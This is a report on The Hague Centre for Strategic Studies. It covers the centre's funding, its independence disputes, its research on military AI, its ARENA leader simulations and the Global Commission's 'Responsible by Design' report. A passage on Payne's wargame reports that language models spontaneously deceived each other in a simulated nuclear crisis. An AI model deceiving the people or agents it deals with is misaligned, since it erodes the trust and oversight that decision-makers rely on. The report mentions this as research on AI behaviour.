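# The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the governance of military AI

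## What the institute is, who pays for it and how it came to military AI

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) is a Dutch think tank that studies defence, international security and geopolitics. Rob de Wijk, a professor of international relations, founded it with a small team of experts. It now has five research programmes and, according to *HCSS Annual Report 2025* (Willemsen, 2025), more than 25 researchers. Much of their work is unrelated to AI. The 2025 publications also cover critical minerals, online extremism and Western misreadings of Russia.

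In AI governance, HCSS is known mainly for running the secretariat of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM, or the Commission), an expert body that the Dutch foreign ministry launched. HCSS did this for about two years, up to 2025. The ministry is also one of HCSS's largest clients, so the institute's funding matters to anyone judging that work.

### Military AI and the places where states discuss it

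Military AI covers more than weapons. Armed forces can use it to predict when a truck will need a spare part, to sort satellite images and intercepted messages, or to recommend a course of action to a commander. A decision-support system, which makes such recommendations, leaves the decision to a person, who may have little time to question them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A treaty on autonomous weapons alone could therefore leave out a system that draws up a list of targets for an officer to approve.

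The main United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place in the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW expert group). The group has met in Geneva since 2017 and works by consensus, so a single state can hold up a result.

The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) cover all of military AI, from logistics to weapons. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, where the decision to set up the Commission was announced, and South Korea hosted the second in September 2024, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea*. A third followed in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Each summit produces a non-binding outcome document that states may endorse.

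### From a TNO unit to a company owned by its managers

Sources give either 2003 or 2007 as the founding date of HCSS, and there is a basis for both. In 2003 TNO, the large Dutch organisation for applied research, agreed with the Clingendael Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in The Hague, to cooperate on a new unit for strategic studies. De Wijk started the unit within TNO's defence and security business. It became a separate think tank in March 2007, and HCSS counts its age from then, celebrating its eighteenth anniversary in March 2025.

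Although HCSS was a separate company, TNO initially held 80 percent of its shares through a chain of subsidiaries. The management team has owned the whole company since December 2019. HCSS lists six managers as the owners: Paul Sinning, the executive director; Michel Rademaker, his deputy; Tim Sweijs, the director of research; and the programme directors Frank Bekkers, Laura Birkman and Gerben Bakker. A three-member advisory board reflects on the institute's strategy. De Wijk is not an owner, but he remains the institute's best-known voice, with a weekly newspaper column and a podcast.

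Paul Sinning leaves as CEO on 1 February 2027 after almost thirteen years (Willemsen, 2026, *Paul Sinning neemt afscheid als CEO van HCSS*). Marijke Wolfs, who has experience in international cooperation, trade and economic security, takes over on 18 January (Willemsen, 2026, *Marijke Wolfs nieuwe algemeen directeur van HCSS*).

### The cyberspace commission as a precedent

HCSS had run a global commission before, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which brought together experts to propose norms for how states should behave online. Bert Koenders, then the Dutch foreign minister, launched it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2017. HCSS and its partner, the EastWest Institute, thanked the Dutch government, Microsoft and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, as founding members, according to the commission's *Launch of the Commission at the 2017 Munich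 Security Conference* (2017). Other funders joined in three tiers, which the commission called partners, sponsors and supporters.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *HCSS hosts the GCSC Hague Dialogue* (2018) describes HCSS as both "initiator and Secretariat" of the commission. In October 2018, HCSS brought Dutch officials, companies and civil society groups to its offices to meet four of the commissioners. By then, the emphasis was moving from writing norms to policy initiatives that might put them into effect.

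The later commission on military AI was set up in much the same way. In both cases the Dutch foreign ministry or its minister launched the body at an international gathering, a panel of outside experts gave it credibility, and HCSS organised it. Both bodies could only make recommendations. Both also had help from elsewhere. When the military AI commission met in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the research group TRENDS hosted the meeting and the British Foreign Office gave additional support, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Cape Town, South Africa*. The arrangement has clear attractions for a medium-sized country, which can circulate ideas under an international name, and for a think tank, which gains access well beyond its home market, but it leaves outsiders unsure whose ideas they are.

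HCSS also came to military AI through work for the Dutch armed forces. *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2023), a set of written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, lists the defence ministry's commissions. They include a €400,000 contract from the army for a knowledge platform on unmanned systems, which ran from 2019 to 2021. In 2020 the ministry's policy directorate paid €125,000 for research on integrating people and technology in the armed forces. HCSS had therefore already done paid military work on related subjects when the first REAIM summit met.

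### Who pays

HCSS gets its income from contract research and research grants, and it also develops its own initiatives. After a dispute in 2023, described below, it promised to publish a client list every year. The latest list, HCSS's *Client Overview 2025* (2026), dates from June 2026 and sorts clients by how much they paid.

| Size band, 2025 | Clients |
|---|---|
| €500,000 to €2 million | Dutch foreign ministry; Dutch defence ministry; Dutch National Police |
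| €100,000 to €500,000 | TNO's defence branch; US Department of Defense; Institute for Water Education; Taipei Representative Office; Dutch ministries of justice and of infrastructure |
| €50,000 to €100,000 | Microsoft; Invest-NL; Korea Foundation; Dutch China Knowledge Network; Amsterdam |
| €10,000 to €50,000 | 24 entries, among them NATO's headquarters SHAPE, the British Foreign Office, the Australian embassy and the energy company RWE |
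| Under €10,000 | 21 entries, among them the peace research institute SIPRI, Oxfam Novib and several Dutch embassies |

The top of the list has changed little. HCSS's *Client Overview 2022* placed only the two ministries in the highest band, with the police, TNO and the US Defense Department's Minerva programme for social science between €100,000 and €500,000. The police have since moved up. The companies lower on the list change more. HCSS's *Client Overview 2023* (2023) listed the chipmaker NXP in the €50,000 to €100,000 band, where Microsoft is now. TNO, once HCSS's majority owner, is still a substantial customer.

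The bands are too wide to show how dependent this makes HCSS on its three largest clients. If those three paid the minimum and everyone else paid the maximum, the three clients would account for a little under a quarter of the listed money. In the opposite case, they would account for about 85 percent. The bands also don't separate payments by project, so they give no figure for the Commission's secretariat.

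Parliamentary answers give firmer figures for the income HCSS receives from PROGRESS, a research programme that the foreign and defence ministries fund jointly and that Clingendael and HCSS carry out. The programme began in 2017 with about €1.6 million a year, according to the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Request for Information (RFI) Progress 2.0* (2019), the foreign ministry's letter to possible bidders for a second phase. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD)* (2023), the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, explained that the budget rose to €2 million a year for that phase, which ran from 2020 to 2023, that each ministry paid half, and that HCSS received about 40 percent of the total. That share is roughly €800,000 a year.

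The defence ministry bought a good deal more research outside the programme. Its 2023 list has seventeen separate contracts, which ran between 2019 and 2024 and total about €2.7 million before tax. The foreign ministry's other orders were much smaller, the largest being just under €40,000 for expert sessions on its international cyber strategy. These figures predate most of the Commission's work.

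Clingendael, the natural comparison for HCSS, has similar top clients. The foreign and defence ministries are the only two clients above €500,000 in its *Income 2024*. HCSS's dependence on the state is thus partly a feature of the Dutch market for this sort of research. Clingendael has a stricter disclosure rule, however, under which clients must accept that it publishes their names each year. It discourages requests for anonymity and considers them only from individuals or foundations. Clingendael is also a not-for-profit organisation, whereas HCSS is owned by its managers. Relying on ministries is a commercial risk too, and Clingendael has been widening its client base partly to soften the effect of budget cuts at the foreign ministry.

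PROGRESS now also covers AI. On 26 November 2026, the two institutes and the two ministries held the programme's annual day, whose theme was how AI and other technologies affect policy and research (Willemsen, 2026, *AI op het wereldtoneel en verantwoord AI-gebruik centraal tijdens 'Dag van Progress'*).

### How independent is it?

HCSS describes itself as independent of political parties and of outside corporate or national interests. Under its ethical standards of August 2023, researchers must formulate their questions neutrally, and HCSS alone decides on content and method (HCSS, 2023). The standards also give clients no say in the findings and require every published study to name whoever paid for it.

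Two of the rules leave room for doubt. A client may refuse to let HCSS publish a commissioned report. HCSS may also keep a client or contract secret for reasons of national security or company confidentiality, so the annual list may be incomplete. Readers can therefore check who funded a published study, but they can't check whether the unpublished studies were less welcome to the clients who commissioned them.

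The institute's independence is probably more vulnerable in the choice of questions. For PROGRESS, the foreign ministry wanted clients and researchers to work closely together on the questions, and it specified that the research should be relevant to policy and was not scientific research. It is reasonable for a ministry to buy research on those terms, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea of an institute that sets its own agenda. A ministry that helps choose the questions can exclude an inconvenient one without changing any findings, and an institute that hopes for the next contract has a reason not to insist on it.

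These doubts became a public dispute on 27 May 2023, when an article in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* accused HCSS of a lack of transparency about its funding and implied that paying clients influenced its reports. HCSS (2023) replied the same day. It accepted that questions about its independence and openness were fair, but said that the article contained several untruths and did not give the institute's side in full. It also said that more than 95 percent of its research led to public reports that named the client. In the same statement, HCSS promised the yearly list, which no law required it to publish.

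Members of parliament then questioned the ministers. Futselaar, a Socialist Party member, asked whether HCSS had a framework contract worth €800,000 a year, the figure given in the article. The defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, said no in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Futselaar (SP)* (2023), explaining that the contract was with Clingendael and that HCSS took part in it. But 40 percent of €2 million is €800,000, so the newspaper seems to have been right about the sum and mistaken only about the form of the contract.

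Futselaar's more serious question was whether the navy and the coast guard had hired HCSS to push subjects to the top of the political agenda. Ollongren denied it. She wrote that the armed forces commissioned independent research to build up knowledge and support decisions, and that the results could enter the debate because they became public. She added that the ministries did not pay firms to influence public opinion.

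The denial deserves some weight because a minister answers to parliament for its truth, but it comes from the customer. Even if every sentence is the researchers' own, a public report on why the North Sea matters may well help a navy in a budget debate. The navy paid €107,000 for such a study in 2021, titled *High value of the North Sea*. Ollongren declined to release the offers and contracts for the commissions outside PROGRESS, citing commercial confidentiality, so parliament could not compare what the armed forces had asked for with what they received. She also rejected a compulsory transparency register for think tanks that want government work.

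None of this is evidence that a client changed a finding. People at HCSS do criticise Dutch politics in public. In his foreword to the 2025 annual report, Sinning wrote that a lack of political direction had delayed key decisions and weakened the country's international credibility. But he was criticising politicians in general, and a paid study that found fault with a policy of the ministry funding it would be stronger evidence of independence.

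Military AI makes the test even harder because the foreign ministry, besides being a client, hosted the first REAIM summit, launched the Commission and had a diplomatic interest in the success of both. The institute's publicity adds to the confusion over authorship. In the annual report, Willemsen wrote that the Commission's report "showed how HCSS research contributes directly to international policy development", although the conclusions belong to the commissioners and HCSS was their secretariat.

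## The institute's own research on AI and war

The studies that HCSS researchers publish under their own names are easier to attribute than the Commission's report. The first appeared in May 2017, almost six years before the first REAIM summit. The early studies were about what armed forces should do with AI, and later ones were about the rules that states might accept. In October 2026, HCSS published a study in which AI agents played political leaders in a crisis.

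### Advice to small armed forces in 2017

De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017) for defence planners in small and medium-sized countries, above all the Netherlands, whose defence ministry supported the work. They thought most planners were too cautious because they pictured the armed forces of the day doing the same jobs with better equipment, whereas AI might change what an armed force is and does.

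They divided AI by capability. Artificial narrow intelligence equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks, and by 2017 it was already in search engines and phones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human performance at any task, and artificial superintelligence would exceed it. They wrote that most experts expected AGI by mid-century, within the period that long-term defence plans cover, and superintelligence fairly soon afterwards.

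They then set these levels against four layers of defence, drawn as circles around the armed forces, and gave advice for the combinations.

| Layer of defence | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Watch the leading countries and buy when an opportunity arises | Review whether the current force structure is robust |
| Defence ministry and support bodies | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
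| Government as a whole | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
| Wider security "ecosystem" outside government | Explore new niches | Explore new niches |

For superintelligence, they recommended a dialogue with everyone concerned and a fundamental rethink of defence.

The advice to wait and buy rested on cost. The United States was spending up to $18 billion on its Third Offset strategy, a significant part of it on AI, and China and possibly Russia would compete. Secrecy and the small number of suppliers already made military equipment expensive. A small country that tried to keep up would probably get less for its money than if it bought from an ally later.

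De Spiegeleire and colleagues expected better value outside the fighting forces, because much of the technology there would come from civilian markets. Algorithms could take over some personnel work, procurement and stock control at the ministry, and reduce paperwork between government departments. The researchers saw the most promise in the outermost layer, preventing conflict and making society more resilient. For example, the sensors and data that doctors use to predict illness might also be useful for security, if the public agreed. Their twelve use cases included algorithmic targeting, automated cyber operations and the analysis of medical records to improve the evacuation of casualties.

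Most of the seven recommendations were about organisation. The three researchers advised ministries to list the applications they could introduce quickly, talk to companies and researchers, and give new ideas a chance against expensive older programmes with powerful supporters. The last recommendation was to start thinking about superintelligence, partly because the subject might open up communication with China and Russia. They also suggested that small and medium-sized powers might be well placed to start an international effort to control AI.

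That suggestion has held up fairly well. The Netherlands took a diplomatic initiative in 2023, although it concerned military AI, not superintelligence. The division between narrow and general AI has held up less well. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models tried to deceive each other without being told to, and reasoned about what their opponents believed. People also use these models to write letters and computer code, so they are plainly not narrow, but whether they count as general depends on how strictly one reads "any task". A planner who waited for AGI to clearly arrive before moving to the second column of the table would probably have waited too long.

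The advice to let larger countries pay for battlefield technology looks weakest in light of the war in Ukraine. Sweijs, Feldhusen and colleagues (2026) studied that war for the Dutch army in *Lessons That Transfer*. According to HCSS's summary, they found that cheap drones and loitering munitions, which can circle over an area before they strike, now give even the smallest units precision weapons. The study concludes that European land forces should urgently integrate drones and counter-drone systems at scale. Sweijs is an author of both reports, so this is a considerable change of emphasis within HCSS.

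The comparison is inexact because a drone may contain little AI. The cover photograph of the 2026 study shows a battlefield covered in fibre-optic cable from drones that human pilots steer by video. But the 2017 argument was mainly about cost, and small armies turned out to be able to afford precision. If the technology also changes from month to month, buying late is riskier than it seemed.

### How rules for military AI might form

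By 2024, governments and international organisations had produced many principles for military AI, but it was unclear how much difference they made. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), by Sweijs and HCSS analyst Sofia Romansky, mapped thirteen initiatives, at least seven of them devoted to military AI. Sweijs was then scientific adviser to the Commission's secretariat, so the paper also shows how someone close to the Commission was thinking a year before it reported.

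Sweijs and Romansky want norms for military AI that cover the whole chain from production through proliferation and deployment to use. Some scholars say no new norms are needed because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and human rights law already apply, and that a debate about new rules could draw attention away from applying the old ones. Sweijs and Romansky accept that the law applies, but they think states still have to work out how it applies to AI, and that rules for the battlefield start too late.

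A norm, in their sense, is a shared expectation about behaviour that has no legal force of its own. They take their account of how norms spread from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. First, "norm entrepreneurs" propose a norm and frame the problem to suit it. If enough important states accept it, others find it more attractive to follow, and acceptance cascades. Finally, states internalise the norm, so that it becomes part of their values, interests and ordinary behaviour. The process doesn't always run in that order, and it can stop before behaviour changes. A state may endorse a norm for the sake of its reputation or a seat in the discussion, or interpret it so broadly that almost anything complies.

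Sweijs and Romansky name three conditions that help a norm to take hold:

- **Adoptability:** important states can agree to the norm because it fits their interests and values. Much depends on who else has adopted it, and whether they are allies or likely enemies.
- **Verifiability:** others can find out whether a state complies, through formal inspections or through less formal monitoring by outsiders.
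- **Enforceability:** others can do something about a violation. States often have few means of doing so beyond condemnation.

Military AI makes all three difficult. Sweijs and Romansky list obstacles that include controlling the inputs to AI, the many different actors involved over a system's life, and telling military uses from civilian ones. States also see AI as crucial to a competitive advantage. Secrecy makes verification harder, though they don't consider it decisive. They point to a project in which Norway and Britain worked out how to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, and to the growing use of open sources.

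The principles that states and organisations have put forward overlap a good deal. Sweijs and Romansky sort them into seven areas:

- compliance with international law
- clear responsibility for what a system does
- the ability to explain and trace its outputs
- less bias and less harm
- reliable performance
- human control over the system
- sharing of experience between states

Beyond existing law and the mitigation of harm, the institute's researchers found little agreement that could guide what a state does. The CCW expert group had produced eleven guiding principles in 2019 and little else by the time the researchers wrote. Critics faulted both the first REAIM summit's Call to Action and a separate American declaration for leaving "responsible AI" undefined.

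They propose going beyond concepts into technical and operational detail, and starting to build a lasting regime of norms, rules and regulations. This is sensible, but two of their own conditions conflict. A promise to respect international law is easy to adopt because the law binds states anyway, but it is nearly impossible to verify from outside. A rule on how an army must test a targeting system would be easier to check, but fewer states would sign it because the army would have to reveal something about the system. Wide support may therefore require vague principles, and more detail won't necessarily bring states closer together.

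Romansky returned to the problem of vague terms in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, an essay published on the website *Defense One* in October 2026. Romansky (2026) argues that the most urgent risk in military AI is that the people shaping it lack a common vocabulary and common data. Generals, engineers, lawyers and human rights campaigners use the word "autonomy" in different senses, and national differences add to the confusion. The essay draws on experience of international meetings, from both the organisers' side and the private sector's. Romansky recommends shared definitions and a way to bring together scattered information about developments and decisions. The AI-Military Integration Database is one such tool, and Romansky wants defence leaders to fund work of this kind.

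The case for shared data seems stronger than the case for a shared lexicon. Romansky acknowledges that some participants want to introduce military AI quickly while others want to regulate it. These groups often dispute the definitions themselves. If a rule covers "autonomous" weapons, a government with a nearly autonomous weapon has a reason to prefer a narrow definition, even if it understands the broad one. A record of which armed forces use which systems, and for what, would be useful even if governments never agreed on what the word means. It would also help with verification, as long as the entries don't depend entirely on what governments and companies choose to disclose.

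### What manufacturers would have to do

HCSS's work on autonomous weapons shows the same gap between principle and practice. The CCW expert group's 2026 report contains a "set of elements" for governing how states develop and use such weapons. HCSS's *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (November 2026) finds that these elements would place few direct obligations on the companies that build the weapons.

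This is partly how international law works, since agreements bind states, which then regulate companies at home. With autonomous weapons, however, the manufacturer makes many of the important choices. Its engineers decide what data a system learns from and how it distinguishes a tank from a tractor, long before a commander sees it. Rules that apply only to commanders and states may come too late to affect those choices.

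HCSS proposes continuous legal reviews of modified systems, along with stronger technical standards. Continuous reviews address a real weakness in one-off reviews, because a software update can change which targets a weapon selects, and the earlier approval then no longer describes the weapon in use. A lawyer can examine a conventional shell once because the shell stays the same. But if every small update requires a full review, the workload will lead armies either to wait for improvements they need in combat or to treat the review as a formality. A workable rule would have to specify which changes are large enough to require a full review.

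HCSS also wants industry and independent experts to have structured input into future international rules. Companies know things about their systems that diplomats don't, but they would be helping to write their own obligations. The independent experts are meant to balance the companies' influence. HCSS would presumably be a candidate for that role, so it too has an interest in the proposal.

### Simulating leaders after a failed ceasefire

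HCSS has also begun to use AI as a research method. Its Datalab has built a simulation platform called *ARENA* (Agentic Reasoning for Escalation, Negotiation and Analysis). The platform simulates each political leader as a generative agent, whose decisions come from an AI model. Each agent works from a five-layer psychological profile, which the Datalab bases on ratings by political psychologists.

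Jesse Kommandeur, Chiara Barontini and Sweijs used the platform for HCSS's *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself* (2026), a study of what might happen if a ceasefire in Ukraine broke down. Seven agents represent the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and NATO. The study pairs each of four events that could end the ceasefire with each of four outside shocks, which range from a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to a cyberattack on Europe's power grid. The shock arrives before the leaders have the first crisis under control. The platform played each of the sixteen scenarios ten times, for 160 runs in total.

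HCSS replays the crisis under different conditions because a real one happens only once. The repetition can show where a crisis is fragile, which leaders push towards escalation or hold it back, and which combinations of events are the most dangerous. HCSS stresses how much depends on how individual leaders behave and whether the coalition stays together. It makes seven recommendations for NATO and European governments, which it says should prepare for de-escalation as well as escalation. Few people in NATO would disagree with advice this general. The method will be more useful if it can identify a particular combination of leader and shock that planners had overlooked.

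Ten runs per scenario are enough to show that a crisis can end in different ways, but they give only a rough idea of how often each outcome occurs. If a nuclear threat had a one-in-four chance of occurring in every run, the probability of seeing none in ten runs would be 0.75 to the power of ten, or about 6 percent. Across sixteen scenarios, the chance that at least one showed no threat, and so looked safer than it was, would be roughly 60 percent. Pooling the forty runs that share a trigger gives a much firmer estimate, but only if the choice of shock makes little difference.

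More runs would solve that problem, but they would not make the agents more like the leaders. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a study which found that AI copies of ordinary people, or "digital twins", do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on. An earlier study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), compared twins with their human originals and identified five systematic distortions. Those researchers could put the same questions to the person and the copy. Nobody can test Vladimir Putin's agent by putting him through the same crisis ten times, and his profile in ARENA depends on other people's judgement of him.

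The escalation may instead come from the AI model and have little to do with the leader. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. They concluded that the source of escalation in such games is unknown and that researchers should look for it. Payne's results make the question more pressing, because the models in his simulation used deception spontaneously. A simulated president's bluff may therefore come from the president's profile or from a tendency of the model.

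The work on digital twins compared full descriptions of a person with short summaries, demographic details alone and an empty description. The same comparison in ARENA would show how much the profiles affect the results. If an agent with an empty profile escalates as often as the simulated Putin, the result is weak evidence about Putin. Researchers could also check the results by swapping two leaders' profiles or running the same crisis on a different model.

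HCSS states that ARENA is not a forecasting tool and offers the findings as hypotheses for others to challenge and replicate. Treated that way, the exercise is useful in the same way as a conventional wargame, because it can make officials think about a combination of events they had not considered. The danger is that readers, such as a minister with little time, may mistake a figure from 160 simulations for a probability.

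HCSS's historical research is a helpful corrective because it counts real wars. In *How Wars End*, Sweijs and Bertolini found that only a fifth of the wars since 1945 had a decisive outcome. Almost a third ended in a ceasefire and a sixth in a peace agreement. These figures give a starting point for judging how likely a ceasefire is, though they can't show how a particular leader would respond to a blockade of Taiwan.

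HCSS's other online tools are more conventional than ARENA. One, GINA, maps diplomatic, economic, military and news networks. Others monitor conflicts, Chinese hybrid threats and the supply of critical materials.

### What the war in Ukraine adds

Much of HCSS's recent work on war draws on Ukraine. Its researchers visited Kyiv in autumn 2025 to see how the armed forces, society and the defence industry had adapted to a long and intense war. *Key Findings Ukraine Visit* (2026) presents support for Ukraine as a direct investment in Europe's security and describes gaps in how Europe adapts and modernises its defences.

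*Lessons That Transfer* turns this into more specific advice for armies. HCSS recommends that land forces have not only drones but also their own precision weapons, several layers of defence against drones, and dispersed supplies, because long-range attacks increasingly threaten the areas behind the front. These recommendations would cost a great deal, and the army that commissioned the study would receive much of the money. That is a reason to compare them with work for other clients, though the battlefield evidence is hard to dismiss.

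Despite its passages on drones, the study finds that leadership, training and the ability to adapt still determine how well forces fight. Ukraine improved quickly because it soon acted on experience at the front. A European army could buy the same drones and still be slow to adapt, so the study recommends stronger measures to speed up learning and reward units that adapt well.

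## The Global Commission: how it worked and what its report recommends

The Commission's members first met in July 2024, about seventeen months after its launch. HCSS describes their mandate as helping the many groups working on military AI understand one another, and so supporting common norms and consistent policy. The Commission had an initial term of two years, and its main task was to write a report guiding governments and others. The report had to cover what responsible military AI means, what it requires at each stage of a system's life, and which forms of governance could bring it about.

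### Members and secretariat

Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the Commission. Most of the 17 commissioners were academics, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell (University of California) and Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences), the political scientist Michael Horowitz (University of Pennsylvania), the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell (Notre Dame), and Kenneth Payne, who later had language models play rival leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. A few came from government, including Brigadier General Ng Pak Shun of Singapore's defence ministry.

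An advisory group of 31 experts supported them. It included Giacomo Persi Paoli and Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and Vincent Boulanin of the peace research institute SIPRI. Matthijs Maas, a co-author of HCSS's 2017 study for defence planners, was also a member.

HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* shows members in every inhabited part of the world, though some of the regional labels are loose. Denise Garcia, for example, is listed under Latin America but works at Northeastern University in the United States. The page lists no affiliations with institutions in Russia, Ukraine or Israel, although the wars in Ukraine and Gaza provide some of the Commission's most important examples.

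Three people from HCSS formed the secretariat. Michel Rademaker headed it, Sofia Romansky was penholder and project coordinator, and Tim Sweijs was scientific adviser. A penholder turns a group's discussions into text and so has some influence over emphasis, even without a vote. Romansky worked with a drafting committee of five commissioners (Thompson Chengeta, Garcia, Horowitz, Jeroen van den Hoven and Jimena Viveros), and three of the experts reviewed the text throughout.

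### Meetings and drafts

The Commission met five times: in Washington in July 2024, Seoul in September, Stellenbosch (near Cape Town) in November, Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and The Hague in June. The Seoul meeting accompanied the second REAIM summit, and the Washington and Hague meetings coincided with NATO summits. This timing probably made officials easier to reach, but it did little to support the Commission's claim to be global.

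Between meetings, the experts wrote 19 policy notes on subjects such as generative AI in weapons and the meaning of human control. The British Foreign Office paid for the series. According to HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications*, the experts chose their own topics and the notes do not represent the views of the Commission as a whole. The commissioners still drew heavily on them.

In 2025 the Commission also answered a request from the UN Secretary-General for views on military AI. Chengeta wrote the first draft of the reply, GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military*. The reply contains no firm proposals because the members were still debating them, but it is a useful record of what some members thought before the final text.

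GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) went through two rounds of outside comment. The first, in February and March 2025, was a "red teaming exercise", in which outsiders look for weaknesses. The second, in July and August, was a "silent procedure", which in diplomacy usually means that a text stands unless somebody objects before a deadline.

Comments came from people at the Red Cross, SIPRI, NATO's innovation fund and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaigning research group. They also came from ten foreign and defence ministries in Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. The acknowledgements list everyone together, so they don't show whether a ministry criticised an early draft, which would be ordinary consultation, or had a chance to object to a nearly finished one, which would be closer to clearance.

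GC REAIM assigns responsibility for the report's views and recommendations solely to the chair and commissioners, but the Dutch and Singaporean governments also contributed to the report. The Dutch foreign ministry, which started the Commission and is a large client of its secretariat, commented on the draft, and the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote a foreword. Singapore's defence ministry employed one of the commissioners, commented on the draft and supplied the main example of a targeting system, which the commissioners describe without criticism.

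None of this shows that a ministry had anything removed, and comments from armed forces can stop a panel of professors from recommending something unworkable. But the commissioners could have printed the comments with their replies so that readers could judge for themselves. The report is best read as the view of independent experts who knew what a group of sympathetic governments thought of their drafts.

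The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced the report at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, according to HCSS, and the Commission then ended its work. In *Remarks at Global Commission of REAIM*, given at a UN event that October, Izumi Nakamitsu (2025) recalled that AI was relatively new to many states when the Commission began. By the time the Commission reported, many speakers in the General Assembly were raising the subject.

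### Responsibility by design

The report's central idea is responsibility by design, which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into an AI system, and into the organisation that uses it, from the start. Somebody must have the task of meeting each requirement at a particular stage, because an officer's good judgement when using the system comes too late to repair bad training data.

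To decide where this matters most, GC REAIM maps twelve kinds of military activity and rates each on four criteria: how far the use differs from civilian AI, how much harm a failure could do, how much the system relies on machine learning, and how easily a problem could spread to other activities.

| Activity | Differs from civilian use | Safety-critical | Machine learning | Risk of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
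| Command and communications; weapons and platforms; cyber and information | High | High | High | High |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Moderate to high | High | High | High |
| Human augmentation | Moderate to high | High | Moderate, growing | Moderate |
| Research and testing; training | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Logistics | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Procurement | Low | Moderate | Moderate, growing | Low |
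| Health and medicine | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Policy | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Personnel and legal work | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The four activities in the top two rows are the Commission's highest priorities. The ratings come from the members' discussions, not from measurements, and the comparison with civilian life strongly affects them. Medicine ranks lower because civilian hospitals use similar systems, even though a mistake can kill. That makes sense only if civilian safeguards also apply in military hospitals. Still, the map corrects a common bias in the debate by putting software that advises a commander on the same level as weapons.

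The report then sets out three guiding principles. Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles. Its makers and users must follow structured design and testing processes that leave ultimate responsibility for critical decisions with human operators. Institutions must give people the training and tools to make informed decisions.

The phrase "human operators" is unfortunate because, read alone, the principle could let a manufacturer or a general pass the blame down to the soldier using the system. The commissioners try to prevent this in the rest of the report. They describe responsibility as shared by many people over a system's life, and they warn against leaving risks to end users who may be unable to fix them. A soldier operating the system is one of those users.

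The five core recommendations are:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on international law and ethical principles, worked out in enough detail to identify unlawful uses.
2. Agree in legally binding form that humans will control the decision to authorise nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout the AI system lifecycle, supported by training and rigorous testing.
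4. Set up a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society, which could grow out of a yearly REAIM meeting.
5. Create a network of experts to advise states and collect good practice.

The third is the most developed. It rests on a framework from the standards association of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which divides a system's life into nine stages, from the first definition of its purpose to review and retirement. Five activities should continue throughout:

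- checking legal, ethical and policy requirements
- recording who is responsible for what, and passing on knowledge
- training people and fitting the system to its users
- testing, monitoring, updating and maintaining the system
- assessing risks

The report also gives separate guidance for armed forces, policymakers and companies. For example, it recommends that companies that make general-purpose AI build safeguards against unlawful military uses and help governments track military repurposing, though the commissioners acknowledge that international law does not make companies directly liable.

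### A targeting system from design to retirement

Suppose an army orders software that combines drone video with intercepted messages, lists possible targets and suggests a weapon for each. An officer accepts or rejects every suggestion. This is a decision-support system, and the five activities would apply to it as follows.

Before anyone writes code, legal and ethical experts identify the rules that apply and plan how the system will meet them. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Software that only gives advice may not fall into any of those categories, so GC REAIM recommends a broader evaluation before deployment. It also wants states to require companies, through procurement contracts, to show early on how they have reduced the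 risks.

During development, the army and its supplier start an audit trail. They log the training data, the model's settings and outputs, software patches and each point where a person intervened. If the army later hits the wrong house, investigators can see whether the cause was an old image, a faulty update or an officer who ignored a warning. A written list of roles makes it harder for people to shift the blame. But the army keeps these records and much of their content will be secret, so a court or a parliament can use them only if the army releases them.

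Officers then need training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without question. They also need to know about anchoring, in which an early estimate distorts later judgement. For example, if the software predicts that a strike will kill two civilians and a newer image shows a family arriving, an officer may raise the estimate too little. Constant use of the software can also erode an officer's ability to weigh civilian harm against military advantage unaided, so the training has to preserve that skill.

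Training is probably the weakest protection. The commissioners write that stress and speed push people to rely on the machine, and they give no figures for how much training helps. People may not apply what they learned in a classroom once heavy fighting begins.

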